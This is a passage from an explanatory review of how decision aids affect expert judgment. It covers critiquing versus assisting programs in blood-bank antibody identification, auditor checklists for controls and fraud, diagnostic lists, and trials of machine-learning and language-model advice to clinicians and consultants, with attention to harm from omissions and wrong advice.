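Technologists have to know many exceptions like this. Treating the panel cells with enzymes, for instance, destroys the reactions of an antibody called anti-Fya, so a treated cell that doesn't react is no evidence against it. Both students and laboratory staff often have serious difficulty with weak antibodies and with combinations of several, according to Obradovich, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical evaluation of the transfusion medicine tutor*. (The study dates from the 1990s, and 2020 is the year in which the journal put it online.)

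### The assistant produced more errors than the critic

The first experiment comparing the two roles was a pilot study with 32 certified medical technologists, reported in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020), another paper from the 1990s that went online later. The assistant version completed subtasks when the technologist asked it to. The critic version left those subtasks to the technologist and monitored the results. Technologists with the assistant made 29% more errors, but that figure doesn't show whether the extra errors came from gaps in the assistant's knowledge.

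The assistant did nothing until asked. These users chose to delegate a step to it and then had to judge work they hadn't done, so they weren't just following an answer that appeared before they had started.

The program could go wrong on the worked panel if it contained the standard rule but not the exception for cells that carry both S and s. For the second patient, it would correctly cross out anti-S and anti-K but wrongly cross out anti-s. A technologist who knew the exception could catch the error by rechecking each crossed-out antibody against the panel, but would have used the program to avoid that work. The remaining candidate also fits every reaction, so nothing in the result would prompt a recheck.

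Technologists made 29% more errors with the assistant than with the critic, but the experiment had no unaided control, so we don't know whether the assistant was worse than no aid at all. Suppose technologists working alone make 100 errors. If the critic reduced that to 50, the assistant would lead to about 65, which is still a large improvement. If the critic reduced it only to 90, the assistant would lead to about 116 and do net harm.

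### The critic compared with no help

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, added the control group that was missing earlier. They compared medical technologists who used a fuller critiquing system, AIDA, with others who had no decision support. Although it was called an assistant, AIDA worked as a critic. Both groups worked on four cases, and the group with AIDA had a much lower rate of wrong diagnoses. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 200,000 times.

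This is some of the clearest evidence of benefit for any aid discussed so far, because the users were trained professionals and the comparison was with unaided work.

But an overall rate across four cases can't show how a critic affects results on a case outside its competence, which is the question most relevant to brittleness. If the critic improved results enough on three cases, the overall difference would be overwhelming even if the critic had no effect on the fourth or made results somewhat worse.

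Even a good result on a single case of that kind would be weak evidence. If 15 people used a critic on such a case and it misled none of them, the true proportion of users it would mislead could still be as high as about 18%. Another case might also expose a different gap in the program's knowledge, with a different effect on users. The evaluation is strong evidence that the critic reduces technologists' errors overall, but it provides little evidence that a critic protects them from the program's errors.

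### What the critic does at each step

In a 2006 report, DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, defines a critiquing system as one that takes a problem and the user's full or partial answer, then comments on that answer. It adds that critics can operate with limited knowledge. A program that has to produce the whole answer needs enough knowledge to complete every step of the task, but a critic with knowledge only of enzymes can still stop someone from ruling out anti-Fya on the wrong panel.

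But a critic can check only the reasoning it has access to. On paper, a technologist might cross out anti-s without recording which cell was the reason. Miller and colleagues describe a teaching program, the Transfusion Medicine Tutor, that solves this with coloured on-screen markers. Users mark each antibody as ruled out, unlikely, possible, likely or confirmed, much as they would with a pen, and the program compares every mark with a model of how an expert would work.

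When a student crosses out anti-s using a cell that carries both S and s, a message appears immediately. It names the antibody and the cell, and explains that such a cell may not react even when the antibody is present. The student can check this against the panel, which is still on the screen.

This message would prevent the error for the second patient in the worked example. What happens if the critic itself doesn't know the exception?

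If the technologist doesn't know the exception either, they cross out anti-s and the critic makes no comment. The answer is wrong, but it would have been wrong without the program too. If the technologist does know the exception, they leave anti-s as a possibility. A critic that looks for missed steps might then flag this as one, giving the reason that cell 2 rules out anti-s. The technologist would know that this reason is unsound. The assistant would have given the same technologist a panel with anti-s already crossed out and nothing to draw attention to the error.

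The critic can do harm in two ways. A technologist who half remembers the exception may give in to the critic's objection and cross out an antibody they had rightly kept. People may also come to treat the absence of a comment as approval and check their own work less carefully than they would alone. Because the technologist works first, both problems are less likely than passive acceptance of a finished answer, but they can still happen.

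Because the program states its reason, the technologist can also check the program's work, just as the program checks theirs. If the program warned only that anti-s "may be wrong," the technologist would have no reasoning to check and could only trust the warning or ignore it.

The critic differed from the assistant in who did the work, when the program gave its opinion and how specific that opinion was. These experiments didn't test the differences separately, so any of them could account for the result. Researchers have since tested one of them on its own by asking people to decide before they see any advice.

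### When the comment should arrive

A critic that comments too late may be useless. *Embedding Computer-Based Critics* distinguishes active critics, which monitor the work continually, from passive ones, which the user has to call up. In a study of designers, people often called up a passive critic only when they thought they had finished, and by then the problem was too hard to repair. In antibody identification, someone who wrongly crosses out anti-s at the start may spend the rest of the case collecting evidence about the remaining candidates.

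Miller and colleagues likewise argue that an immediate message has much more effect than the same information in a summary at the end. This was a design principle rather than a finding, because they had only watched two university classes use the program and had not yet run a controlled test.

However, when the program comments immediately after each step, the technologist has formed a view of that step but not of the whole case, so a wrong early comment could steer everything that follows, much as an early route suggestion influenced what pilots examined. The tutor's designers limited this risk in the function that displays the program's interpretation of a set of results. They instruct students to interpret the data themselves first, and arrows then appear only under the antibodies about which the students failed to draw the right conclusion. This also spares students from reading about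 things they already know.

### False alarms and errors that the critic misses

A critic that checks many small steps needs to be very accurate, because most steps are right. Suppose technologists mark 20 conclusions per case, and 1% of them are wrong. In 100 cases, that is 20 wrong marks and 1,980 right ones. A critic that caught every wrong mark and objected to only 2% of the right ones would produce 20 useful comments and about 40 false alarms. With two out of three comments mistaken, users might reasonably start to dismiss them all.

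Some critics do much better than that. *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* (2024) tested DiscovErr, a system that checks the treatment of people with type 2 diabetes against clinical guidelines. Two diabetes experts reviewed its comments. Both judged 89% of them important, and only one judged a further 8% important. This is encouraging about false alarms, but it doesn't show whether doctors who received the comments would treat patients better, or what they would do with the mistaken ones.

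Errors that the critic has no rule for are harder to deal with. Adding the exception about S and s helps, but an antibody can be so weak that it fails to react even with a cell that carries s alone. The builders could add a rule for that too, but other exceptions would remain.

The Transfusion Medicine Tutor partly remedies this by checking whether the final answer is plausible, however the student reached it. Some answers are rare, such as anti-C alone in a patient whose blood is Rh-negative. Others fit the data badly, such as anti-K when the only strong reactions are in the test that technologists read straight after mixing. One expert calls such answers "unicorns" and advises anyone who reaches one by normal methods to recheck it more closely. The designers included cases that had led practising technologists to unicorns.

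This check can catch a mistake without identifying its cause, so it may work on cases the builders never foresaw. But it would not have caught the error in the worked example, because anti-E is a common antibody and explained every reaction on the panel.

### Users who can't do the first pass

Critiquing also depends on a user who can make a reasonable attempt at the problem. The participants in both comparisons were qualified technologists. A beginner who doesn't know where to start might get little from a program that responds only to mistakes. Or they might make marks at random and use the messages to find the answer, in which case the critic would work as a slow assistant.

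The results with students suggest that critics can help beginners if an instructor teaches with them. In Obradovich and colleagues' evaluation, none of 15 students solved a case correctly at the start. After they worked with an instructor who used the tutoring program, 87% of their answers to later cases were correct. Another 15 students used the same program with its tutoring functions turned off, and their success rate rose by 20%. The instructor may account for some of the difference.

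Even so, the tutor's results contrast sharply with those of the 13-step form for the light bulb problem, which did not help its users with a second problem. The tutor let students do the work and explained their mistakes. If a similar critic teaches working technologists the exceptions, they could get better at cases the critic doesn't cover, though a rise in scores on later cases doesn't by itself show that they have.

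All the comparisons between assistant, critic and unaided work in this section come from one research group and one laboratory task. The task suits a critic unusually well because it breaks into small steps that people can record as they go, experts largely agree on what makes a step sound, and there is time to read a message before anyone receives blood. A payroll clerk's calculation has most of these features. A pilot's judgment about how far to stay from a growing storm has fewer, since there may be no specific step that a program could flag as wrong.

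## Checklists and diagnosis programs in auditing and medicine

The blood-bank critic checked a technologist's reasoning step by step, but most checklists only name things to consider. The user has to look into each one and decide what it means. Even a list with no mistakes can leave its user worse off because of what it leaves out.

Suppose an auditor is reviewing a furniture company's internal controls, meaning its procedures for preventing errors and theft. Her checklist has 20 questions about payments, such as whether two managers sign every large cheque. She answers them all correctly, and every answer is reassuring. But no question covers who orders the timber and who confirms its arrival. The warehouse manager does both, so he could confirm deliveries that never came and share the money with the supplier.

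Without the list, she might have followed one order from beginning to end and seen the same signature on both forms. Instead, she spends her time on the 20 questions, and the last one is an obvious place to stop. This differs a little from the mechanical work that Glover, Prawitt and Spilker had in mind, because an auditor who thinks hard about every question can still stop too early.

Of course, she might also have missed the warehouse problem without the list, along with several of the 20 points.

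### Aids that limit what an auditor can enter

An auditor using a paper checklist can note something odd in the margin, but a computer program might accept only answers to its own questions. In *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes*, Poh Sun Seow (2011) compared a more restrictive aid with a less restrictive one in an experiment on internal controls. People who used the more restrictive aid were less able to identify items that it did not prompt them to consider.

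Seow compared two designs with each other, not with unaided work, but the comparison suggests that part of the damage from an incomplete list comes from the software around it. A designer can change that software without knowing what the list is missing. Mălăescu and Sutton (2015), in *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on cognitive load*, report that earlier research also found restrictive systems harmful when a decision requires knowledge from outside the system, as Sutton's theory predicts.

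Restrictiveness can also help with one part of a task and hurt another. Murthy and Wheeler (2017), in *The Effects of Decision-Aid Design on Auditor Performance*, gave practising auditors a questionnaire about a company's controls. Auditors who saw the questions one at a time evaluated the controls more accurately than those who saw them all together, but were less accurate about the overall strength of the system and how much further testing to recommend. Perhaps they concentrated on each question and paid less attention to how the answers fitted together. A firm that checked only the individual answers would choose the version that led to worse conclusions. Again, the study compared aids only with each other.

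### Fraud checklists

Auditors use lists of "red flags", or warning signs, to judge whether a company's managers may have falsified its accounts. No rule gives the correct level of risk, so this judgment is less structured than tax work. But researchers can test whether a checklist makes auditors more or less suspicious of a company that did commit fraud.

In 1989, Pincus tested a red-flag questionnaire on auditors using two cases, one involving fraud and one not. Wood recounts in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* that auditors who used the questionnaire rated the risk in the fraud case lower than auditors without it, while in the other case it made no significant difference. A questionnaire that simply made everyone more lenient should have lowered both ratings, but this one significantly lowered only the rating for the company where suspicion was justified.

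Pincus compared auditors who used the questionnaire with auditors who did not, so her result is evidence that it did harm, though from a single fraud case. She suggested that auditors with the questionnaire may have considered fewer of the relevant facts. She also suggested that auditors without it may have concentrated on bad signs, while the questionnaire led its users to consider good and neutral ones as well. If the second explanation is right, the questionnaire did harm by including too much, and adding the missing items would not have fixed the problem.

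Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, also compared aided and unaided work, giving 69 auditors a case from a US Securities and Exchange Commission enforcement action over fraud. Some had a standard risk checklist. Some also had a standard audit program, a ready-made list of tests to carry out, while others designed their own tests. The checklist again led to lower risk ratings. The auditors with the standard program planned a less effective set of tests, judged against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated.

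The finding about the standard program is the stronger of the two, because a weaker set of tests could leave the fraud undetected, while a lower rating is only a number on a scale. A standard program presumably suits ordinary audits, and someone hiding a fraud may hide it where the usual tests don't cover. Auditors with the standard program were also no more willing to consult a fraud specialist, who might have fixed the plan. But the experiment used only one case and doesn't show whether the standard program would have improved the plan for an honest company.

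Wood ran a newer experiment with 140 senior auditors, who averaged just over three years' experience. They read about a fictional textbook publisher. In the high-risk version, the chief executive's family held four of the seven board seats, and managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals. In the low-risk version, the other six directors were outsiders and managers received a fixed salary. Half the auditors also read irrelevant facts, for example that the company had dropped one of its 11 holidays. About half had a checklist of 19 red flags to mark as present or absent.

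The table gives their average ratings of the likelihood of fraud, from 0 to 9.

| Version of the company | Irrelevant facts | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| High risk | No | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| High risk | Yes | 6.50 | 6.60 |
| Low risk | No | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Low risk | Yes | 4.82 | 5.37 |

Wood concludes that the checklist impaired judgment, because irrelevant facts lowered the ratings of auditors who had it by 0.63 on average and barely changed the ratings of those who didn't. Wood's explanation is that a list of red flags encourages auditors to compare the company with a typical fraudulent one, so anything that doesn't match reassures them, even a change in the number of holidays.

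The ratings offer little evidence that the auditors would have done better without the checklist. When the file included irrelevant facts, as any real audit file would, the two groups rated the high-risk company almost the same. Without those facts, the checklist users were more suspicious. They also distinguished more clearly between the two versions of the company. With irrelevant facts included, their high-risk and low-risk ratings differed by 1.68 points, compared with 1.23 for the unaided auditors.

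The unaided auditors' ratings also changed when irrelevant facts were present. In the high-risk version, their average rating rose by 0.53, about as much as the checklist users' rating fell. The average change across both versions obscures this because the unaided group's rating fell in the low-risk version. Chance may explain some of these changes, as there were only 15 to 20 auditors in each cell of the table. Wood's experiment therefore doesn't repeat Pincus's finding that a checklist makes auditors less suspicious of a risky company.

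In *Cue usage in financial statement fraud risk assessments*, Jean-Lin Seow (2009), not the Seow of the restrictiveness study, tested a deliberately incomplete checklist. The case contained six warning signs. The checklist covered three of them, along with three signs absent from the case, and its users knew that it was not exhaustive. Seow gave the checklist to 51 of 107 company directors and 62 of 119 accounting students. The others had no aid.

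Students with little technical knowledge found about one more of the six signs with the list than without it. The list made no detectable difference to how many genuine signs the directors found. The more knowledgeable directors seemed to count more irrelevant facts as evidence when they had the list, but this effect was only marginally significant.

If the list had made the directors feel their search was complete, they should have found fewer signs. Jean-Lin Seow had expected the list to prompt knowledgeable directors to look for more signs, including some that experience had wrongly taught them to associate with fraud, and the weak result points that way. But a total out of six could hide a gain on the three listed signs and a loss on the three unlisted ones. To detect harm from what the list omits, researchers would need to compare people with and without the list on the unlisted signs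 alone.

A checklist can also widen an auditor's search. Liu (2012) asked 154 people with about a year's auditing experience to plan how they would question a client's staff about an accounting issue. Those given either a short instruction on planning or a detailed checklist planned to ask more questions and speak to a wider range of staff than those given no aid. Their plans seem better, but the experiment did not test what the plans would uncover.

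### A list of 17 possible diagnoses

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues tested omission more directly in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*. They asked 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. For each patient, the students watched a short video, chose from 30 tests, such as a chest X-ray or a recording of heart sounds, and then gave a diagnosis.

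Twenty-nine students had a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which came in two versions. One version included the correct diagnoses for the first three patients but not for the last three, and the other did the reverse, so each patient was typical for one version and atypical for the other, even though all six had textbook symptoms. Because the same patients appeared in both conditions, any difference between the conditions was probably not due to some patients being harder to diagnose.

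A control group of 30 students had no list. Another 31 also had no list but were told to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them at the end. The students with a list were given the same instruction.

| Condition | Correct final diagnosis | Right diagnosis among those written down | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Average time per patient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No list | 49% | – | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
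| Instruction only | 53% | 69% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 89% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| List without it | 43% | 66% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

The list clearly helped when it contained the right diagnosis. When it did not, accuracy was six percentage points lower than in the control group. This difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.602), so the experiment neither establishes harm nor rules it out. A rough calculation that treats each answer as independent gives a range from about 19 points worse than no list to 7 points better.

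Even if the six-point drop is real, the list would do more good than harm for most purposes. Under the break-even formula from the first section, with all errors equally serious, the list would lower overall accuracy only if it omitted the right diagnosis for more than 81% of patients (0.26 / 0.32). If the true drop were 19 points, the threshold would be 58%. Both thresholds would be considerably lower if missing an unlisted diagnosis killed the patient.

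Students with the incomplete list also had the instruction, so comparing them with the group given only the instruction is arguably a better way to estimate the effect of the list itself. The control group is the right baseline for asking whether students did worse than with no aid. The gap between the incomplete-list and instruction-only groups is ten points, but it could also be due to chance, and the instruction-only group had scored slightly higher on a test of medical knowledge beforehand.

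Students with an incomplete list spent the longest on each patient and ordered about as many tests as everyone else, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that they read the list, felt finished and stopped. They also wrote down the right diagnosis almost as often as students with no list to copy from. In at least 23% of cases (66% minus 43%), they had written down the right diagnosis but chose another, compared with at least 16% for students given the instruction alone. If the incomplete list did harm, it may have made a listed diagnosis seem more credible than one the student had thought of, but this is a guess based on small differences.

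The effect on confidence is better established. Students with the incomplete list were significantly more confident than the control group but no more accurate. In a hospital, a more confident doctor might be less likely to ask a colleague or order another test after settling on a diagnosis.

Kämmer and colleagues had warned the students that the right diagnosis might not be on the list. The warning may explain why they kept looking, but nobody used the list without being warned, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the warning helped.

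### Programs that suggest diagnoses

A fixed list is the same for every patient with the same complaint. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers built programs that listed diagnoses based on a patient's own symptoms and test results. The programs' performance is now only of historical interest, but researchers also used them in experiments to study how doctors respond to good and bad lists.

In *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999) had 108 physicians diagnose written cases with a program covering more than 650 disorders. The physicians did significantly better on easier cases and on those where the program could give better information. They were more likely to choose the right diagnosis when the program displayed it, and could pick out a helpful suggestion from irrelevant ones.

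Berner and colleagues had no control group, so the results can't show whether poor lists did harm or simply failed to help.

In *Effects of a Decision Support System on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Users*, Elstein, Friedman and colleagues (1996) asked sixteen physicians and senior medical students to each diagnose nine cases, first alone and then with a program called ILIAD. They could list up to six diagnoses each time. The researchers made the task harder by removing the definitive findings from the case descriptions, which was sensible because a doctor who already has the decisive result has less need of a program.

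Without the definitive findings, ILIAD's list contained the right diagnosis in only 38% of cases, which was better than the residents but worse than the fully trained internists. In more than 70% of cases, the program's output did not change where the right diagnosis ranked on the user's own list. Users mostly kept their opinions, which would have protected them from the program's omissions but also limited how much they benefited.

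Everyone wrote down their own diagnoses before seeing ILIAD's, so the program worked rather like the critic in the blood bank. People who saw its list at the start might have responded differently. The design provides an unaided answer for every case, but some improvements could have come from thinking about the case a second time.

*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) reports a larger study of ILIAD and another program, QMR. Among 144 physicians working on difficult cases, the share of lists that included the right diagnosis rose from 46.4% to 50.8% after they used a program, according to *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2015). The 2015 paper also describes a study of a program called Isabel, in which 39 physicians left out an average of 5.06 clinically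 important diagnoses when working alone and 4.61 with the program. So a program that supplies a list can reduce omissions overall, even though its own lists are incomplete.

In Kostopoulou and colleagues' own trial of 297 general practitioners, those who saw a list of possible diagnoses early on were about six percentage points more accurate than a control group. This complicates the lesson from flight planning, where early suggestions narrowed what pilots examined. A good list may need to come early to be useful, because it affects which questions a doctor asks. But an incomplete list would also be more likely to lead the doctor to ask the wrong questions if it came early, and an average gain doesn't show how often that happens.

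The 2021 trial *Accuracy and usability of a diagnostic decision support system* randomly assigned 102 medical students to diagnose three written cases of rheumatic disease either alone or with Ada, a program that asks about symptoms and ranks possible diagnoses. The table shows how often each group put the right diagnosis first in each case.

| Case | Ada's own list | Students alone | Students with Ada |
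|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 29% | 37% | 47% |
| Second | 51% | 87% | 84% |
| Third | 4% | 35% | 20% |

Ada brought no significant benefit overall. In the third case, it almost never put the right diagnosis first, and students did worse with it than without it, as we would expect if the program did harm. But a gap of 15 points between groups of about 50 could be due to chance, especially since this was the worst of three cases. In the first case, students with Ada did better than both Ada alone and the unaided students, but that result is just as uncertain.

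### Omissions and wrong recommendations

On the third case, Ada's list put a wrong diagnosis first nearly every time and left out the right one about half the time. Users have to notice these two faults in different ways.

An omission from a list should be harder to notice than a wrong recommendation, particularly for a beginner, who knows fewer of the things that might be missing. If a program reads a heart tracing as normal, the doctor can look at the tracing and disagree. When a list leaves out a diagnosis, there is no false statement to check, so the doctor has to think of the diagnosis unprompted or notice that some finding doesn't fit anything listed.

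A wrong recommendation can do more damage than an omission, even when it is easy to notice, because it steers the user towards a particular answer. Kämmer and colleagues cite research in which correct computer readings of heart tracings improved physicians' accuracy and incorrect ones lowered it. In their own experiment, an incomplete list did not clearly lower accuracy. The medical evidence of harm is therefore stronger for wrong recommendations than for omissions, but the two experiments used different tasks and participants, and neither compared the two faults directly.

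Pincus found harm from lists that made no explicit recommendation, as did Asare and Wright, but neither study established that the missing items caused it. Poh Sun Seow's experiment examined unprompted items separately, but the reported effect is a difference between two aids rather than a comparison with no aid. The two experiments that compared a deliberately incomplete list with no list, one with directors and one with medical students, both told users that the list was incomplete. Neither found a clear loss in how often people identified what mattered. An experiment that gave the same incomplete list with and without a warning, alongside an unaided group, would show whether the warning prevented a loss.

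Omissions may also go uncorrected for longer than wrong statements. If a patient turns out to have a condition that the program called unlikely, the record contains a wrong statement that someone can trace and correct. But the furniture company's file contains 20 correct answers, and a manager reviewing it with the same checklist would find nothing to change.

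## Machine-learning and language-model assistants in professional work

The questions in MR-ABW, the Dutch benefits program, did not cover the circumstances behind a sanction, and a careful official could have found this gap by reading them. A machine-learning system has no such list of questions. It learns patterns from examples, and nobody has written down which cases it covers. Its builders know how often it was right on their test cases, but not which of next year's cases it will get wrong.

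Language models, which learn to produce text from large collections of writing, also give less warning when a case is unusual. MYCIN at least replied "unrecognized response" to an unknown bacterium, but a language model can write as smoothly about a disease it gets wrong as about one it gets right. However, its users, like those of the tax chatbots, can type in facts that a form has no box for.

### Clinicians labelling medical notes

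Hospital notes are full of ambiguous shorthand. "MS" can mean mitral stenosis, multiple sclerosis, medical student or mental status. Before researchers can search such notes by computer, someone has to mark each medical term and label it with the right concept from a vocabulary of more than 400,000. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had 18 clinicians, 14 of them medical students, do this job for about eight hours each.

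In the first stage, the clinicians picked out the terms themselves. Five of them, chosen at random, then had to search for every label. Six got ten recommended labels for each term, and these included a correct label 83% of the time. For another seven, the researchers removed some of the correct labels from the recommendations, so that a correct label appeared only 73% of the time. Everyone could search the whole vocabulary.

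For terms that even the full-strength program could not label, the clinicians kept searching more than 80% of the time and did about as well as the group without recommendations. They had apparently learned which terms the program could not handle.

Participants did much worse on terms whose correct labels the researchers had removed. The program appeared able to handle these terms, and the weakened group searched further only 73% of the time. This group marked and correctly labelled 53% of the terms, compared with 76% in the other groups. Some recorded that no label existed, and others chose a similar but incorrect one, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram. People with no recommendations did significantly better on the same terms, so this is harm by the strict standard, although the groups were very small.

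In the second stage, the program marked and labelled 76% of the terms before the clinician opened the note. It gave 15% of those terms the wrong label. Three clinicians worked without these suggestions, and each of the others worked with one of three versions of them. The median clinician accepted a wrong label unchanged only 17% of the time. Individual rates ranged from 8% to 58%, with no clear link to how well the clinicians had done in the first stage.

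Suggestions did more harm on terms that the program had left unmarked. Clinicians with suggestions marked 58% of these terms, and those without marked 74%. Most research on incomplete checklists lacks this comparison. A control group of three people is weak evidence, but the clinicians' own earlier results support the finding. On similar terms, the results of those who now had suggestions fell by 12% on average from the first stage, while the results of those without rose by 4%.

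The participants didn't notice. In the exit survey, everyone who had received suggestions said they made the remaining terms easier to mark. One participant who reported double-checking for unmarked parts had dropped from 63% to 37%.

The suggestions still slightly raised the total number of terms correctly labelled, because people working alone missed some of the easy ones. A hospital that wants to count its patients with diabetes should probably accept that trade-off. It is less acceptable if the labels will train the next version of the program, as Levy and colleagues point out, because the new version would learn from notes that contain the old version's omissions.

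### Consultants and a task chosen to defeat the model

In a much larger experiment in 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in using it (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026). By "jagged" they mean that the model may be able to do one task but not another that seems equally hard to a person.

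An online summary, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), reports results for 758 consultants. On 18 tasks about developing and selling a new product, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it. The researchers designed another task, a business case combining a spreadsheet with interviews, so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% answered it correctly, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

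The comparison with an unaided group makes this good evidence of harm, and the sample was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. But the result comes from one business case, which the researchers chose because it was hard for the model, so a firm can't use it to estimate how often its consultants would meet similar cases.

According to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), the working paper came out in September 2023 and *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026. Nobody seems to have directly replicated the study or published a rerun of the business case with a current model. Current models would probably solve the case, since GPT-4 is now several generations old. The case would then be typical for the new aid, so a rerun would not show how consultants treat a case that the new aid gets wrong.

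### Doctors with right advice, wrong advice and none

Medicine has the most trials of this kind. Two of them allow a comparison of all three conditions.

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, 2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students. Participants diagnosed each picture without help, then saw them all again with probability scores from what they took to be an AI. The researchers had made up the scores, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 pictures and a wrong one for three.

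In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a real language model and mistakes it actually made. Forty-six doctors who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing the model's answer with passages cited from guidelines and a textbook. The table's "before" and "after" rates for this trial were calculated from the paper's counts of who changed which answers.

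| Trial | Advice | Cases | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hedman and colleagues | Right | 18 of 21 pictures | 67% | 83% |
| Hedman and colleagues | Wrong | 3 of 21 pictures | 41% | 25% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Right | 644 of 736 answers | 73% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Wrong | 92 of 736 answers | 52% | 34% |

In both trials, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about as many percentage points as right advice raised it. If all errors are equally serious, the harm from wrong advice would cancel the benefit of right advice when 50% of the advice was wrong for the eardrums, and about 47% for the skin questions. The advice was actually wrong about one time in seven for the eardrums and one in eight for the skin questions, so average accuracy rose by 11 or 12 points in each trial.

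For the eardrum pictures, accuracy was 58 percentage points higher after correct advice than after wrong advice. But 26 points of that gap existed before anyone saw the advice, because the three pictures with wrong advice were harder.

Neither trial had a group that answered twice without advice, and people do sometimes change their minds on a second look. Hedman and colleagues' counts suggest that this explains only a little of the switching. Participants abandoned a right answer 9% of the time when the advice agreed with it and 54% of the time when the advice was wrong, though answers to difficult pictures may be less stable even without advice. Accuracy fell among experienced doctors as well as students. On the three pictures with wrong advice, doctors with at least 11 years of practice went from 56% to 36% correct, and medical students from 35% to 17%.

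Chanda and colleagues also asked the doctors whether each cited passage supported the model's answer. Among doctors who had been right when the model was wrong, those who saw no support for the model's answer gave up their own in two of 25 cases, while those who thought a passage supported it gave up theirs in 15 of 23. The citations may have led these doctors to abandon the right answer, but doctors who already doubted their answer may also have been readier to see support in a passage. Either way, doctors can mistake a passage on the right topic for evidence that the model's answer is correct.

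### Doctors who resisted wrong advice

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, got a more reassuring result with a newer model, GPT-5. They gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. Participants with GPT-5's suggestions included the right diagnosis among their three guesses 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those without AI. Only one of 69 answers that had been right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

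That rate is less impressive than it looks, because the 69 answers seem to be all those the AI group got right at first, including the ones where GPT-5 was also right and there was no reason to change the answer. A quarter of the group's first answers were right, and the group gave roughly half of the trial's 556 answers, so about 70 were right at first. The share lost when GPT-5 was wrong must be higher, though one loss is still very few.

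The AI group's accuracy before seeing any suggestions was oddly low, at 25.4%, compared with 37.2% for the group that never received any. Perhaps people put less effort into an answer they know they can revise. If so, first answers understate what people can do alone, and trials that use them as the baseline, including the two in the table, will overstate the benefit of advice and understate its harm.

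Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, reports in its article *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that explanations from a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy remained steady when the AI was wrong.

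However, the two groups had different tasks. Zewe explains in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians listed possible diagnoses. A list can include both the AI's wrong suggestion and the physician's own correct one, so the format may explain some of the physicians' resilience. Physicians also deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own, which is consistent with the flight-planning and blood-bank research. Zewe adds that people did much better than the AI when an image showed atypical symptoms or unrelated features, so a physician's independent first opinion would be most valuable in those cases.

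### Wrong advice without an unaided group

Other widely cited results can't show harm. A review called *Augmentation or erosion* calls Dratsch and colleagues' study of 27 radiologists "the clearest experimental estimate" of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations despite contrary evidence. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, as does the last column of the table.

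*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT-4o recommendations on six cases, and they scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The other half could consult recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they scored 73.3%.

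If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, it averaged about 62% on the altered ones. Bentegeac and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which AI-trained physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. If the cases in the two trials were similarly difficult, physicians who saw planted errors may still have done better than they would have without a language model. They may have found useful reasoning in recommendations that reached the wrong conclusion, or the cases may have been easier.

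*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared how often doctors made the same errors as an assistant when they could and couldn't see its suggestions. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o ran during every consultation, but the doctor saw its suggestions in only 140 of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 57% of the time, compared with 40% for doctors who couldn't see it. Most of the apparent copying would therefore have happened anyway, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

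The assistant helped most on the hardest quarter of the cases and seemed to do slight harm on the easiest. This appears to reverse the usual pattern, though a case that is hard for a doctor may be well within the assistant's coverage. The result may also reflect how Cusacovich and colleagues measured difficulty, which was by how well unaided doctors did in the same trial. If those few doctors happened to do well on a case, it would count as easy, and the aided doctors would tend to look worse on it by comparison.

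### Coverage that moves

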